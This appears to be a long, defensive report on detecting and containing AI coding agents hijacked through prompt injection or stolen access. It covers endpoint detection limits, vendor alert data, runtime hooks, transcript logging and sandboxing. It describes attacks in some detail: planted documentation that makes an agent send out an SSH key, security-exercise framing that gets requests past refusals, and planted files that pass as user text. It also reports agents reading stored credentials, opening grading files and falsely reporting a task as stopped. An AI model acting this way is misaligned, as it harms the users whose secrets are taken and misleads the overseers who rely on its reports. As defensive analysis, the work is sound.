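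An intruder can also ask again after a refusal. When Luo and colleagues gave eight of the combinations five independent attempts at each task, the average share of technique-based requests that succeeded at least once rose from 46% to 70%. Presenting the request as a security exercise raised the success rate of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on these tasks from 22% to 50%. In the Nx attack, however, Wiz found that mentioning security testing led to more refusals, so the effect of this kind of excuse can depend on the model.

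Filters that screen requests before they reach the model didn't reliably block the technique-based ones. About 29% got past Meta's Llama Guard 4, and 84% got past OpenAI's moderation service.

AdvCLI doesn't measure how much an intruder gains from an agent. It assumes an attacker who can type requests to the agent but can't run commands without it, whereas an intruder with a foothold can. It also doesn't compare the agent with a person or a script attempting the same tasks. The benchmark includes only tasks that experts had reproduced on the test network, which had no endpoint detection, so success rates would probably be lower on a defended company network.

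The exact percentages probably don't apply to the agents people use now. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so failures caused by a lack of skill should become rarer. The percentages for full chains could change the most, because one mistake at any stage can ruin the attempt.

Willingness is harder to predict. Claude Code started 3 of the 40 direct requests with Sonnet 4.5 and 13 with the newer Opus 4.7, so a later model isn't always more cautious. The harness also affects willingness. DeepSeek V4 Pro started 4 of the 26 full chains in ReAct, a basic agent loop, and 23 in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. To learn how often its own agent would refuse, an organization therefore has to test the model and harness together, and repeat the test when either changes.

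## Why is a steered agent hard for endpoint detection to recognise?

An agent that carries out a stranger's request has to open files, start programs or contact servers. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records much of this activity, but the records can look the same as those of the agent working for its owner.

### How a record becomes an alert

An endpoint detection and response (EDR) product runs a sensor on each computer to collect reports from the operating system as programs run. When a program starts, the sensor typically records its name, its command line, the user's account and the program that started it (its parent). It also records many file changes and network connections, along with the program that made each one. The product adds reputation data, such as who signed a program, how common it is on other computers and whether anyone has linked a web address to past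 attacks.

A rule is a condition that these records can satisfy. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the classic example of a document editor starting a command shell. Editors rarely need to do this, but malicious documents often make them do it, so the pairing is suspicious even when both programs are legitimate. Rules for AI agents work similarly. One from the software company Elastic, *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, matches when an AI tool opens credential files, SSH keys, browser data or a command shell's settings.

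What happens next depends on how the maker set the rule. A blocking rule stops the action. Other rules raise an alert for an analyst to investigate. A silent rule only records that the condition occurred, which may become useful if other evidence turns up on the same machine.

Reputation data is little help in recognising a steered agent, because a known company signed the program and many people run it. Intruders had already made reputation less useful by using stolen logins and trusted tools. According to The Hacker News, the EDR maker CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware. EDR makers therefore now rely more on behaviour.

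Behavioural rules work best for programs with a narrow job. A printer driver doesn't need to read SSH keys, so even a single read is suspicious. An agent's job has no such limit. In *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) recorded the system activity of three coding agents for Sysdig. In one session, an agent went through its loop five times in 10 seconds and started 64 programs, while the developer saw a single response. They conclude that an agent resembles a person at the keyboard more than a conventional program, because its behaviour depends on a prompt that changes every time.

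### Two reads of the same key

Suppose a developer can't log in to a server and asks an agent to find out why. The agent opens the developer's SSH key to check whether the file is damaged. The next day, the developer asks the agent to set up a new project, and a stranger's text in the project's documentation leads the agent to open the same key.

If EDR records the reads, both records show the same developer account, signed agent and file, and Elastic's rule would match both. The reads differ in the instruction behind them, which reached the model as text in a prompt, and conventional EDR doesn't record prompts. The prompt also travels to the model over an encrypted connection, so a record of that connection shows where the data went but not its contents.

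Hernández and Lo Prete make the same point about indirect prompt injection, which happens while the model is processing text. A system monitor can't observe that processing and records only the actions that follow. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) says that traditional endpoint controls can't see the prompt or the tool call. Shteinberg (2026), writing for Microsoft in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, says that local agents run as ordinary processes with little context for security teams. Both companies were announcing products that supply some of this context, so they had a reason to stress the gap, but the gap follows from what EDR collects.

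Canale and Soulis offer a more exact version of the argument, although they studied a different problem, namely how a company can find agents that employees run without approval. They describe what a detector can observe about a running program $p$ as a pair

$$x(p) = (\beta(p), \iota(p)).$$

$\beta$ is a program's behaviour, such as which programs it starts and when it connects to the network. $\iota$ is its identity, which consists of its name and the names of the services it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if their behaviour matches but their identities differ. For example, an agent that contacts a model and runs commands might be the twin of a script that contacts an ordinary web service and runs the same commands. A detector that uses only $\beta$ can't tell twins apart, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the script.

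Canale and Soulis tested behavioural detection on one Windows computer with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads, three of which were exact twins of agents. One simple rule matched any program that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. A second applied the same condition only to programs that run scripts. Both rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software package installation. Their own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is an AI provider, flagged none of the harmless workloads and detected each agent in most of its runs.

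That solution doesn't carry over to a steered agent. If $w$ is the agent reading the key for its owner and $s$ is the same agent reading it for a stranger, then

$$\beta(w)=\beta(s) \quad\text{and}\quad \iota(w)=\iota(s).$$

A detector can tell an agent from a script by checking identity, because the two contact different services. But a steered agent is the same program as before and contacts the same model provider, so even a detector that checks both identity and behaviour cannot distinguish a read caused by an attacker from one made for the user.

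A steered agent looks like a legitimately used one only as long as their records match. *The Era of Semantic Security* (Hand, 2025) goes further and calls legitimate and illegitimate uses of agents indistinguishable. It compares a misused agent to an insider threat, an employee who abuses access that they are supposed to have. The comparison fits the moment when the agent reads the key, but "indistinguishable" is too strong for a whole session. The owner wants to repair a login, while the stranger probably wants to copy the key to another computer, which usually requires a further action that EDR could record.

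An analyst also needs to know whether that further action is unusual for the task. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a gap between what an agent is trying to do and what the system records. A system monitor can't distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one. Their tool captures the agent's exchanges with the model as well as its actions, and gives both to a second model to review. In one test, planted text led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The second model identified this as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal of building a program. It could do so only because it had been given the goal, which ordinary EDR records don't include.

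### A week of alerts from working agents

Rules written to detect intruders also match agents doing ordinary work, because agents do so many things. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, examines seven days of data from its customers' Windows computers in June 2026. It counts the machines on which a rule matched activity by an AI agent or a program the agent had started, and sorts the matches by MITRE ATT&CK tactic.

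| Tactic | Share of blocking matches | Share of silent matches |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Execution (running code) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | 4.1% or less | 38.5% |
| Command and control | 4.1% or less | 34.0% |

The two columns differ partly because Sophos decides which rules block an action. A program that decrypts saved passwords is dangerous enough to stop immediately, while a slightly odd network connection is usually only worth noting. The table therefore reflects Sophos's rule design as well as what agents do. The labels also describe what an action resembles, so an agent that contacts servers and starts other programs can match a command-and-control rule even when no intruder is giving it orders.

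The most common credential rule accounted for 42.6% of the blocking matches in its category. It detects programs that use a Windows service to decrypt login data saved in a browser. Sophos traced one case to Claude Code using a browser skill from GStack, a popular set of skills for coding agents. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly harmless, but still thinks blocking it was right because password thieves do the same thing.

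In another, less clear case, Claude Code was running in a mode without permission checks. It closed the user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the logins Windows had saved. Sophos says this would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call, but doesn't say who or what prompted Claude Code to do it.

Many of the execution matches had more ordinary causes. One rule, more than five years old, looked for command formatting that attackers used as a mild disguise. Agents now format commands in a similar way, so Sophos has adjusted the rule. In other cases, agents tried to run programs with a low global reputation, none of which appeared malicious. Such matches are expected on developers' machines, because a newly built program doesn't exist anywhere else.

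Codex triggered EDR rules by repeatedly trying to download the Python installer from Python's official website. It first used a built-in Windows tool that intruders often abuse, and EDR blocked several attempts over about ten minutes. Codex then switched to another built-in tool, which EDR also blocked. Sophos points out that changing methods after a failure used to help analysts distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but it is now a weaker clue because agents do it routinely.

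Cursor tried to place a script in the folder of programs that Windows runs when a user logs in. EDR blocked this too. The file's name suggested that the script was meant to start an application the user was working with, but Sophos didn't have the script's contents and couldn't confirm this.

These examples show that harmless agent work can trigger serious alerts, but the percentages don't show how often. Sophos doesn't report how many computers ran agents or how many of those had a match. The 56.2% is a share of the computers that had a match, so it excludes any that ran agents without triggering anything. A company therefore can't use the figures to estimate how many alerts its own agents will produce.

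The data also lacks a comparison group. Developers install packages and download tools without agents too, and the same rules may match their work almost as often. Counting machines rather than alerts stops one very active laptop from dominating the results, but it doesn't show how many alerts analysts had to handle. One week of data can't establish a trend, although Sophos believes the number of matches is growing from a low level.

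Sophos also judged from context whether an agent's activity was benign. If planted text had steered an agent into actions that resembled ordinary browser automation, Sophos could have classified them as harmless. The data is good evidence that false alarms occur, but it can't show how many of the matches were false. Sophos calls the data a "short signal dump" and says it needs more monitoring.

### An unresolved case on a Mac

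On 23 July 2026, two investigations at Elastic led to the same developer's Mac. One started from a web domain with a poor reputation that a program running under Claude Code had contacted. The other started from a group of related alerts, including one for an AI tool that had set something up to keep running after the session ended.

The investigators first looked at the preceding days. On 20 July, Elastic's software had flagged a VPN program on the Mac as malicious, which also happens with legitimate commercial VPNs. On 21 July, a script contacted an analytics service, apparently to retrieve data rather than send it. The same day, a general-purpose utility wrote to the file where Claude Code keeps its project memory. An intruder might want to change that file, but Claude Code could also have used the utility to update it. On 22 July, the number of programs that AI tools started on the Mac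 rose sharply.

The session on 23 July was more serious. Claude Code was running with fewer approval prompts than usual, and most of the activity came from command shells beneath it. Elastic reconstructed four main steps:

- A shell repeatedly tried a login page at a temporary web address until the page responded. It then sent a username and password and retrieved figures, including some about spending and advertisements.
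- The session started a tunnel, a connection that makes a program on the laptop reachable from the internet without any change to the firewall.
- It set up background programs to keep the tunnel working after a restart and to check regularly that the public address still responded.
- It checked whether related programs were running.

The activity could have been an intruder building a way back into the computer. Malware often contacts its operator's server repeatedly until it gets an answer, and the background programs would have kept the intruder's access open. The password went to an address at a free tunnel service that attackers also use. Some of the status messages were in Russian, which might look like a clue to who was running the session.

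The same records also fit a developer who had built a small dashboard for tracking advertising costs and wanted to open it from elsewhere. The developer could have asked Claude Code to put the dashboard online, wait for it to start, log in to test it and keep it available. The repeated attempts would then have been checks that the program was ready. Many developers use the same tunnel services this way, and many speak Russian. The final check was for programs related to the dashboard, not for security software, which an intruder would have had more reason to look for.

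Elastic didn't prove either explanation. The tunnel services have a poor reputation, but developers use them as well as attackers, so their presence couldn't settle the question. Some technical details were also missing, including the full command that started the tunnel, so Elastic had to reconstruct what such a command usually looks like. More records of this kind might have clarified what happened, but probably not who wanted it. The most useful evidence would have been the request that started the session and the owner's confirmation or denial that they had made it.

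Elastic still recommends treating such a case as high severity. Even if the owner had asked for every action, a private administration page was now reachable from the internet, and its password appeared in records of the commands. A security team could close the tunnel and change the password without deciding whether there had been an intruder. Elastic therefore advises analysts not to dismiss alerts automatically because a trusted agent started the process, and to record both explanations, a request from the owner and an intrusion, when the evidence supports both.

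It also matters which program the agent started and why. On the same Mac, a command printed Claude Code's own login token from the keychain, the protected store where macOS keeps passwords. This is documented behaviour of Claude Code, although it looks like theft when seen alone. In another case, a Cursor session tried to extract decrypted keychain data and select logins for other services. Endpoint controls blocked it without needing to establish who had given the instruction.

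### One hijack among thousands of alerts

A security team can investigate one case like the Mac in detail, but not every alert if harmless agent work produces thousands. The following example uses invented numbers to show how quickly this becomes a problem.

Suppose a company has 5,000 laptops with agents. On each laptop, harmless agent work triggers one alert every two weeks, so the company gets 2,500 such alerts a week. In one particular week, an outsider also hijacks one agent, and EDR raises one alert about it. Precision is the share of alerts that concern a real attack:

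$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{2{,}500+1}\approx 0.04\%.$$

In this example EDR detects every hijack, but an analyst who opens an alert at random has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of finding a hijack. Checking every alert for ten minutes would take 417 hours a week, which is more than ten full-time analysts can do. Ten minutes may be too little, since Elastic examined several days of records from one computer and still couldn't decide.

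Precision, the share of alerts that are real hijacks, is low because hijacks are rare compared with harmless work. Ten hijacks in the same week would raise it to about 0.4% with the same rules. Nobody knows how common hijacks really are, so a company can't calculate its own precision in advance.

Suppressing alerts when a trusted agent is the parent process would save all 417 hours in the example, but it would miss the only hijack. An installed agent can reach most of what its owner can, and suppression would give intruders a new reason to use one, because the agent could perform actions without the alerts that their own program would raise.

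More selective changes to detection rules leave fewer gaps. The Hacker News, discussing Sophos's findings, suggests narrowing the rules triggered by repeated downloads or odd command formatting. A security team could exempt such activity only when it comes from a known agent and stays in that agent's working folder, or when the download comes from a reputable source. Alerts about access to stored credentials would stay on, since reading credentials is risky whoever asked for it.

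A team can also look at events together. Reading a key may be normal on its own, but it is more suspicious when followed by a connection to a server that nobody at the company has used before. The table continues the invented example.

| How the team handles alerts | Harmless alerts per week | Does the hijack still raise an alert? | Precision if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them | 2,500 | Yes | 0.04% |
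| Narrow the noisiest rules | 1,000 | If it triggers one of the remaining rules | 0.1% |
| Require a suspicious sequence | 20 | If it follows that sequence | 4.8% |
| Suppress everything under trusted agents | 0 | No | None |

Requiring a sequence makes the workload manageable, but the team has to guess in advance what a hijack will look like. Elastic has a rule that uses parentage to highlight alerts instead of suppressing them. It finds endpoint alerts that have an AI tool among their ancestor processes and reports them together. This helps an analyst find the related events, but it doesn't determine who gave the instruction.

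Rules can be much more precise when the defender knows what the agent is supposed to be doing. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) ran Codex on known tasks in an isolated virtual machine and recorded the system calls of every program Codex started. The paper's rules raised an alert if, for example, a program read a private key, changed files outside the working folder or contacted a server that wasn't on the task's list. Half of the 50 runs included a skill with a planted instruction to run a malicious script.

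The agent carried out the planted instruction in 18 runs, and the rules caught 14 of these (78%). They raised no alerts in the other 32 runs. This is good evidence that system records can sometimes reveal a steered agent. The rules caught every attack of four kinds but none of the fifth, in which the harmful change stayed inside the permitted folder and didn't involve the network. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose.

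Precision in this test was 100%, but more than a third of the runs contained a successful attack, a far higher share than a company would normally see on its laptops. With no false alarms in 32 runs, the true false-alarm rate could also still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. If each of the 5,000 hypothetical laptops runs ten tasks a week, or 50,000 in total, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 50 false alerts for the one hijack, a precision of about 2%. A security team could handle 50 alerts, but it would first need a list of permitted servers for each task, and people often give agents tasks that nobody planned for.

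Agents also stray from their tasks when nobody is steering them. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 task-model pairs in which the agent passed all the tests in all three runs. In 16 pairs, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task. Of those 16, the agent contacted an irrelevant web service in 8 and read the grading files in 6. Straying from the task is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that an outsider is in control.

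### Agents that work through the screen

Nearly all of this evidence concerns agents that run commands, and these agents leave a record each time they start a program. An agent that clicks in an application the owner has already opened may not start a new program, so EDR might attribute a saved file or a network connection to the application rather than to the agent.

The security company BeyondTrust has examined how attackers could control a computer through a computer use agent while blending into normal system behaviour. Measuring how often endpoint detection would miss this kind of attack would require testing many agents and tasks against several products. An agent that relies on a remote model sends network traffic to it, so a company that knows which of its computers should contact an AI service could still notice one that shouldn't. That traffic would be much less unusual on a computer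 whose owner uses an agent every day.

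## What can be seen from the agent's own records?

Ordinary endpoint records usually lack the prompt, which is often the only way to tell a hijacked agent from one doing its assigned task. The harness and the company that runs the model both have the prompt, and security products now collect it from both, either while the agent is working or afterwards.

### Finding the agents

A company can only inspect agents it knows about. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals, and 68% rated their visibility into AI agents as high. Yet 82% had, in the past year, found an agent that their security, IT or governance staff hadn't known about. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) reports these figures from the viewpoint of Token Security, which commissioned the survey and finds agents for its customers. The two answers can both be true, because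 finding an unknown agent may have made some teams confident.

Microsoft Defender, which includes Microsoft's EDR product, can list the agents on a company's computers. This feature became generally available on Windows and macOS on 29 October 2026, according to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026). It covered more than 50 agents and MCP servers, up from about 20 types of agent in June. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), summarizing a Dark Reading report, reports 60 types on Windows by 17 November, with 65 planned.

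Microsoft Defender recognizes supported agents from their activity on computers that the company has enrolled, and it creates an inventory entry for each one. The entry lists the agent's name, version and maker, along with the device and the user's account. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so a person who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop gets a single entry. The inventory therefore shows who has an agent and on which device, but not how much they use it.

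The inventory also lists the MCP servers in each agent's configuration, sometimes with a server's address or the command that starts it. A security team can use this to see which servers the agent could connect to, but not which ones it has used.

Some of an agent's settings are visible too. Shteinberg explains that a security team can search for agents that approve their own actions and run under an account with access to live systems, and can have Defender raise an alert whenever a new one of these agents appears. In Shteinberg's example, a map links the ChatGPT desktop application to an Amazon cloud account, and from there to stored files, servers and an encryption key. The application has no cloud permissions of its own, but it inherits the account's.

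### What happens at a hook

An agent hook is a point where the harness pauses so that outside software can inspect the agent's work. Defender's runtime protection uses three hooks: when the user submits a prompt, before a tool call runs, and after a tool returns its result.

Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that fetches a project's documentation to answer a question. The page contains hidden text telling the agent to read a file of secrets and send the contents to an outside address. The checks would run as follows:

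1. The user asks the question. The harness passes it to Defender, which finds nothing wrong.
2. The model requests the documentation page. Defender inspects this tool call before the harness carries it out, and a request for documentation looks normal.
3. The page comes back. Defender inspects the text and detects the hidden instruction.
4. In block mode, Defender stops the agent from acting on it, notifies the user and sends the security team an alert. In audit mode, it also raises an alert but lets the agent continue.

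If Defender missed the hidden text, it could still catch the attack when the agent tried to open the file of secrets, because Defender also checks that tool call.

For several agents that have no suitable hooks, Defender inspects the network traffic between the agent and the model. This doesn't work for agents that use HTTP/3 (a newer web protocol) or certificate pinning, which makes a program accept only particular certificates from a server.

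The table combines the lists in jeffreyappel.nl's *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* and also includes Codex CLI, which Microsoft had added by August 2026.

| Method | Agents |
|---|---|
| Hooks | Claude Code, Claude Desktop in Code mode, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI, the GitHub Copilot app, and the Visual Studio Code extensions for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot |
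| Network inspection | OpenClaw, Ollama Desktop, ChatGPT Classic, and ChatGPT Desktop in Chat mode |

Defender can discover Cursor, but Cursor is on neither list, so an agent can appear in the inventory without any runtime protection. In *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, Miller (2026) described the protected range in June as "narrow but important", and it has grown since.

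Runtime protection was still a preview on 29 October. On 17 November, Microsoft announced in *defender news* that it was generally available on Windows. The announcement didn't extend it to macOS, so on a Mac, Defender could find the agents but not inspect their prompts in this way.

CrowdStrike sells a comparable product that covers Claude Code. The software Forever Security used to stop the malicious package also monitors agents as they work.

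### How well the checks work

Microsoft advises companies to start in audit mode on a small set of devices, review the alerts for one to two weeks and report false alarms before blocking anything. Its setup guide includes no detection or false-alarm rates.

A trial in audit mode lets a company count false alarms. It can't reveal missed attacks, because Defender raises no alert for them. To estimate those, the company would have to plant harmless test instructions on an isolated machine and see how many Defender catches. The company should also confirm that the protection is working. A reader of jeffreyappel.nl's guide had turned everything on, but Microsoft's own test produced no alert, and nobody explained why.

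False alarms could add up because each task involves many checks. Suppose a company's agents carry out 50,000 tasks a week, each with one prompt and 20 tool calls. Defender checks the prompt once and each tool call twice, before and after it runs. That makes 41 checks per task, or 2.05 million a week. If one check in 10,000 produces a false alarm, the company gets about 205 false alarms a week. In block mode, each one could interrupt someone's work.

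Like the harness's own rules, hooks cover the request to run a script but not what the script then does. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, a practitioner's guide, therefore describes runtime protection as an additional layer, not a replacement for EDR.

Like auto mode's classifier, a scan for planted instructions is less useful against an intruder who operates the agent directly. Microsoft has separate detections for some of these cases. In November, it announced that Defender could detect when someone takes over a developer's GitHub account by phishing and misuses Copilot CLI. Defender can then disable the account and end its sessions.

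### What the Compliance API records

Anthropic's Compliance API lets companies with a Claude Enterprise plan retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. In August 2026, Anthropic extended it to Claude Code and Cowork sessions on users' own computers. The extension began as a beta, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*.

The agent has to send its prompts to the model on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic can record each session there without installing anything on the laptop. The transcript contains the user's messages, Claude's replies, the tool calls and the text the tools returned. Other companies' security platforms can import it, as Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* explains.

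Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* warns that the transcripts show what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". If Claude Code runs a script, the transcript contains the command and whatever the script printed. If the script also copied a file without printing anything about it, the copy doesn't appear in the transcript.

The transcripts also leave out Claude's reasoning, the system prompt (the maker's standing instructions to the model), the configuration of MCP servers, and all images. Missing images matter most for an agent that works through the screen. A placeholder replaces each screenshot, so an investigator may see that the agent clicked at certain coordinates but not what was there.

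An agent may have been running even if a search of the API finds nothing, because the API leaves out some sessions. It covers people who are signed in with their company's Enterprise account. It doesn't return Claude Code sessions that use a separate API key or reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It also leaves out sessions for which the company has arranged for Anthropic to keep no data, and it can't cover agents that use another company's model.

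Investigators can easily misread the transcripts that do exist. Each message has a role, either "user" or "assistant", but the user role covers tool results as well as what a person typed. It also covers instruction files, which appear as ordinary user text, as skills can. A planted instruction file could therefore look like a request from the developer. Kramer had a similar problem on a smaller scale when an early version of the Blacklight tool counted the agent's messages and the human's together, which inflated the message count for Claude.

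By default, the API also cuts each tool input and each piece of text in a tool result to 10,000 bytes, or a few pages of English. Planted text further down a long web page would be missing from the transcript unless the investigator requested the longer version, which allows about 1 MiB.

Claude Code and Cowork can also send records to a company's own server through OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. These records can include details that the Compliance API lacks, such as the project folder and the type of terminal, but they usually contain less of what the tools returned.

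### An investigation from both sides

An investigator who has both transcripts and endpoint records can use each to fill gaps in the other. In this invented case, a developer asks Claude Code to fix a project that won't build. The company has turned on auditing for the folder that holds SSH keys, so its Windows laptops record when a program opens a key.

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Transcript | The user asks Claude to fix the build. Claude requests the project's setup notes. |
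| 10:02:09 | Transcript | The notes come back, with a line telling AI agents to run a "check" script. Claude requests the script. |
| 10:02:11 | Process | Claude Code starts a shell, which starts the script. |
| 10:02:12 | File | The script opens the developer's SSH key. |
| 10:02:13 | Network | The script sends 6 kilobytes to a server that no other company computer has contacted. |
| 10:02:15 | Transcript | The script's output, "check passed", comes back. Claude tells the user that the build is ready. |

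The investigator must first confirm that both sets of records describe the same session. The Compliance API doesn't identify the device, so the investigator has to match the records by user, time and the wording of the command. The wording is the best of these, especially if the developer had several agents running at once. The times are less exact because Anthropic gives all the messages from one request to the model the same timestamp. The transcript shows that the script ran between 10:02:09 and 10:02:15, and the process record narrows this to 10:02:11.

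The transcript shows where the instruction came from. The developer's message doesn't mention the script, which first appears in the setup notes, so the notes almost certainly led Claude to run it. Someone with only the process record couldn't tell whether the developer had asked for the script.

The transcript doesn't show that anyone read the key, because the script opened it directly. Claude never requested the key or received its contents. Only the file record shows that the script opened it, and the investigator might not have had that record without auditing.

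It is less certain what data left the machine. The network record shows the destination and the amount of data, but encryption would normally hide the contents. The six kilobytes sent are enough for an SSH key, and the timing makes theft likely. The company should replace the key without waiting for proof and check whether anyone has used it to log in to its servers.

An intruder with a foothold could have produced the same endpoint activity by starting the session and asking for the script in the user's message. In the transcript, the request would then look like the developer's own decision. The process record might help by showing that an unfamiliar program, not the developer's usual terminal, had started Claude Code.

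If someone had used a stolen account to send the request from a phone, even the start of the session could look normal. The investigator would need the account's login records and the developer's recollection, because the transcript shows which account sent the request but not who was using it.

If the instruction had come from a planted file that the harness loaded automatically, it would appear as user text in the transcript. The investigator could compare that text with the instruction files on the laptop. If the intruder had since deleted the file, Anthropic's copy might be the only record of what it contained.

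### How long the records last

The records in this example would not all survive for the same length of time.

| Record | Location | Retention | Could someone with the owner's account alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own history | The laptop | Depends on the product and its settings | Yes |
| Compliance API transcript | Anthropic's servers | Six years by default | Not through the API, which is read-only |
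| OpenTelemetry records | The company's servers | The company decides | Not normally, once they have left the laptop |
| Defender's endpoint records | Microsoft's servers | 90 days built in, as a preview in November 2026 | Not normally, once they have left the laptop |

The 90-day figure comes from Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026). A company that relied on it and discovered the theft after four months could still learn from the transcript that Claude ran the script, but the records of the key and the unknown server would be gone. In organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, the transcript could be deleted before those records, because Anthropic keeps it for at most 30 days.

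A company can set its own retention period for transcripts, but it can't recover messages it has already lost. A longer period applies only to messages recorded after the change, because each message expires according to the period in force when Anthropic recorded it.

Long retention also creates risks for the people in the records. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords, web addresses or personal data in the transcripts. If Claude had opened the SSH key with its own file tool, the text of the key would have gone to the model as a tool result, and by default a copy would have stayed in the transcript for six years. Anyone who gained access to the company's transcripts could then find the key. The histories on a laptop are valuable to intruders for the same reason, but the company's transcripts cover many employees at once.

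Staff may also discuss their health, their pay or a dispute with a manager while using an agent for work. The API can list sessions showing only the user, product and times, so an investigator can find the session that matches an endpoint alert and open only that transcript. The company has to choose to limit its reading this way, because the access key that lets it read one transcript also lets it read the others.

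### Records that the same account can alter

An intruder using the owner's account can change or delete the agent's history on the laptop, so an investigator shouldn't rely on it alone. It is still worth collecting, because differences from Anthropic's copy could reveal tampering.

Runtime protection is harder to switch off because Defender's tamper protection guards the setting that controls it against unauthorized changes. The alerts also go to the security team's portal, where an intruder on the laptop can't normally delete them.

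Anthropic's copy is also safer from an intruder on the laptop, but it depends partly on what the laptop sends. The harness resends earlier messages when a conversation continues, so an intruder who has altered the laptop's saved copy could get false history into Anthropic's record. Anthropic marks replies attributed to Claude that it can't match to anything Claude produced, which would help expose an invented reply. It can't check the user's messages this way, because they always come from the laptop.

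## Which measures limit what a steered agent can reach?

Detection depends on working out who wanted an action, and the records often don't show this. Containment doesn't require knowing it, because an agent without access to a file can't open it whether the request comes from the owner, a planted web page or an intruder. The drawback is that the limit also applies when the owner has a good reason to ask.

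### Removing access that tasks don't need

The easiest measure is to remove access that the agent has but doesn't use. On a Mac, the broadest such permission is Full Disk Access. Once the owner removes it from the terminal application that starts the agent, macOS checks each protected folder separately again. The owner sees more permission dialogs, and other tools that run from the same terminal, such as a backup script, may stop working. Starting the agent from a second terminal application that never had Full Disk Access keeps those tools working. Neither change protects the keys that command-line tools keep in hidden folders.

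Owners can also limit an agent's reach by disconnecting its connectors. Once the MCP server for the company's email is disconnected, the agent can't search the mail through it, whatever its permission mode. The owner has to reconnect the server when a task needs it, and many people will probably leave it connected to save time.

### Sandboxes, accounts and virtual machines

Stronger measures run all or part of the agent in an environment with less access than the agent's owner has. They differ mainly in how much the agent still shares with the rest of the computer.

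An agent in an operating system sandbox stays on the owner's system, often under the owner's account. The sandbox starts quickly and doesn't need a copy of the project, but some ordinary tools need more access than it allows. For example, an installer that writes to a shared folder will fail unless the owner widens the limits or lets the command run outside them. Programs inside and outside the sandbox also share a kernel, so a kernel flaw can defeat the sandbox.

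A sandbox's protection also depends on how much of the agent runs inside it. In experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found that the agents' own access checks sit in individual tools, so an agent could use the shell to make a file change that its file tool had blocked. If only the shell is sandboxed, the file tools can still open files that the shell can't. Sandboxing the whole agent closes both gaps, but screen control and some connectors may then stop working. Li and colleagues also found that helper agents inherit the main agent's permissions, so splitting a job among several agents doesn't reduce each one's access.

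A separate user account relies on the file permissions that already keep people who share a computer out of each other's files. An agent with its own account can't open the owner's private folders or use the owner's browser session. The owner has to share each folder the agent needs and redo the setup for any programs and logins that exist only in the owner's account. A separate account doesn't restrict network access by itself, so the agent can still send out anything it can read.

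A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files and network but still uses the core of the computer's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and an attacker who takes over everything inside it must still break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. A virtual machine uses more memory and disk space than a container, and an agent inside it can't use the owner's applications. The virtual machine also loses much of its protection if the owner attaches too many folders, such as a developer's whole home folder, which exposes most of the developer's private files.

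Virtual machines also give the owner a dependable way to stop an agent. Li and colleagues found that a coding agent could report a task as stopped while the task's process kept running. Shutting down the virtual machine ends every process in it.

### Network allowlists and short-lived credentials

A network allowlist names the addresses the agent may contact, and a firewall or proxy outside the agent blocks the rest. If planted text leads the agent to read a secret, the agent can't send it to a server that isn't on the list. Allowlists take work to maintain because agents look up documentation and download packages from many sites. A missing address interrupts the agent's task, but broad entries that prevent these interruptions also let the agent contact more servers than it needs.

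A permitted address can also lead to the wrong recipient. A chat service delivers messages to outsiders as well as colleagues, and a code-sharing site hosts strangers' projects alongside the company's own. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) found this gap in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running the OpenClaw assistant inside a container with a filtered network. NemoClaw blocked requests to arbitrary web addresses, but the assistant still sent messages to people it had no permission to contact. The paper recommends applying the same restrictions to web browsing, email, messaging and shell commands, since an attacker who finds one channel blocked can try another.

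Credentials are safest where the agent can't read them. A gateway outside the agent's environment can hold a key and add it to each request, so the agent can use the service but can't copy the key. NemoClaw keeps credentials out of the agent's direct reach, and an attempt to collect them failed in the same tests. A gateway will also add the key to harmful requests, so the key should allow only what the task needs.

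A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, which limits what a thief can do with it later. If the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack had lasted only an hour, they would have been useless by the next day. But expiry does little against attacks as fast as Adversa's demonstration or the intrusion that Sysdig recorded. In those cases, the credential's permissions matter more.

Short-lived credentials also need a service to issue them, and a long task may fail when one expires. Some online services offer only keys that last until someone cancels them.

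### An account for the agent on Windows

Conventional Windows programs run with their user's full access to files, so Microsoft had to add a boundary for agents. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) introduced this boundary, called the agent workspace. The first agent to use it was Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in applications and works on local files.

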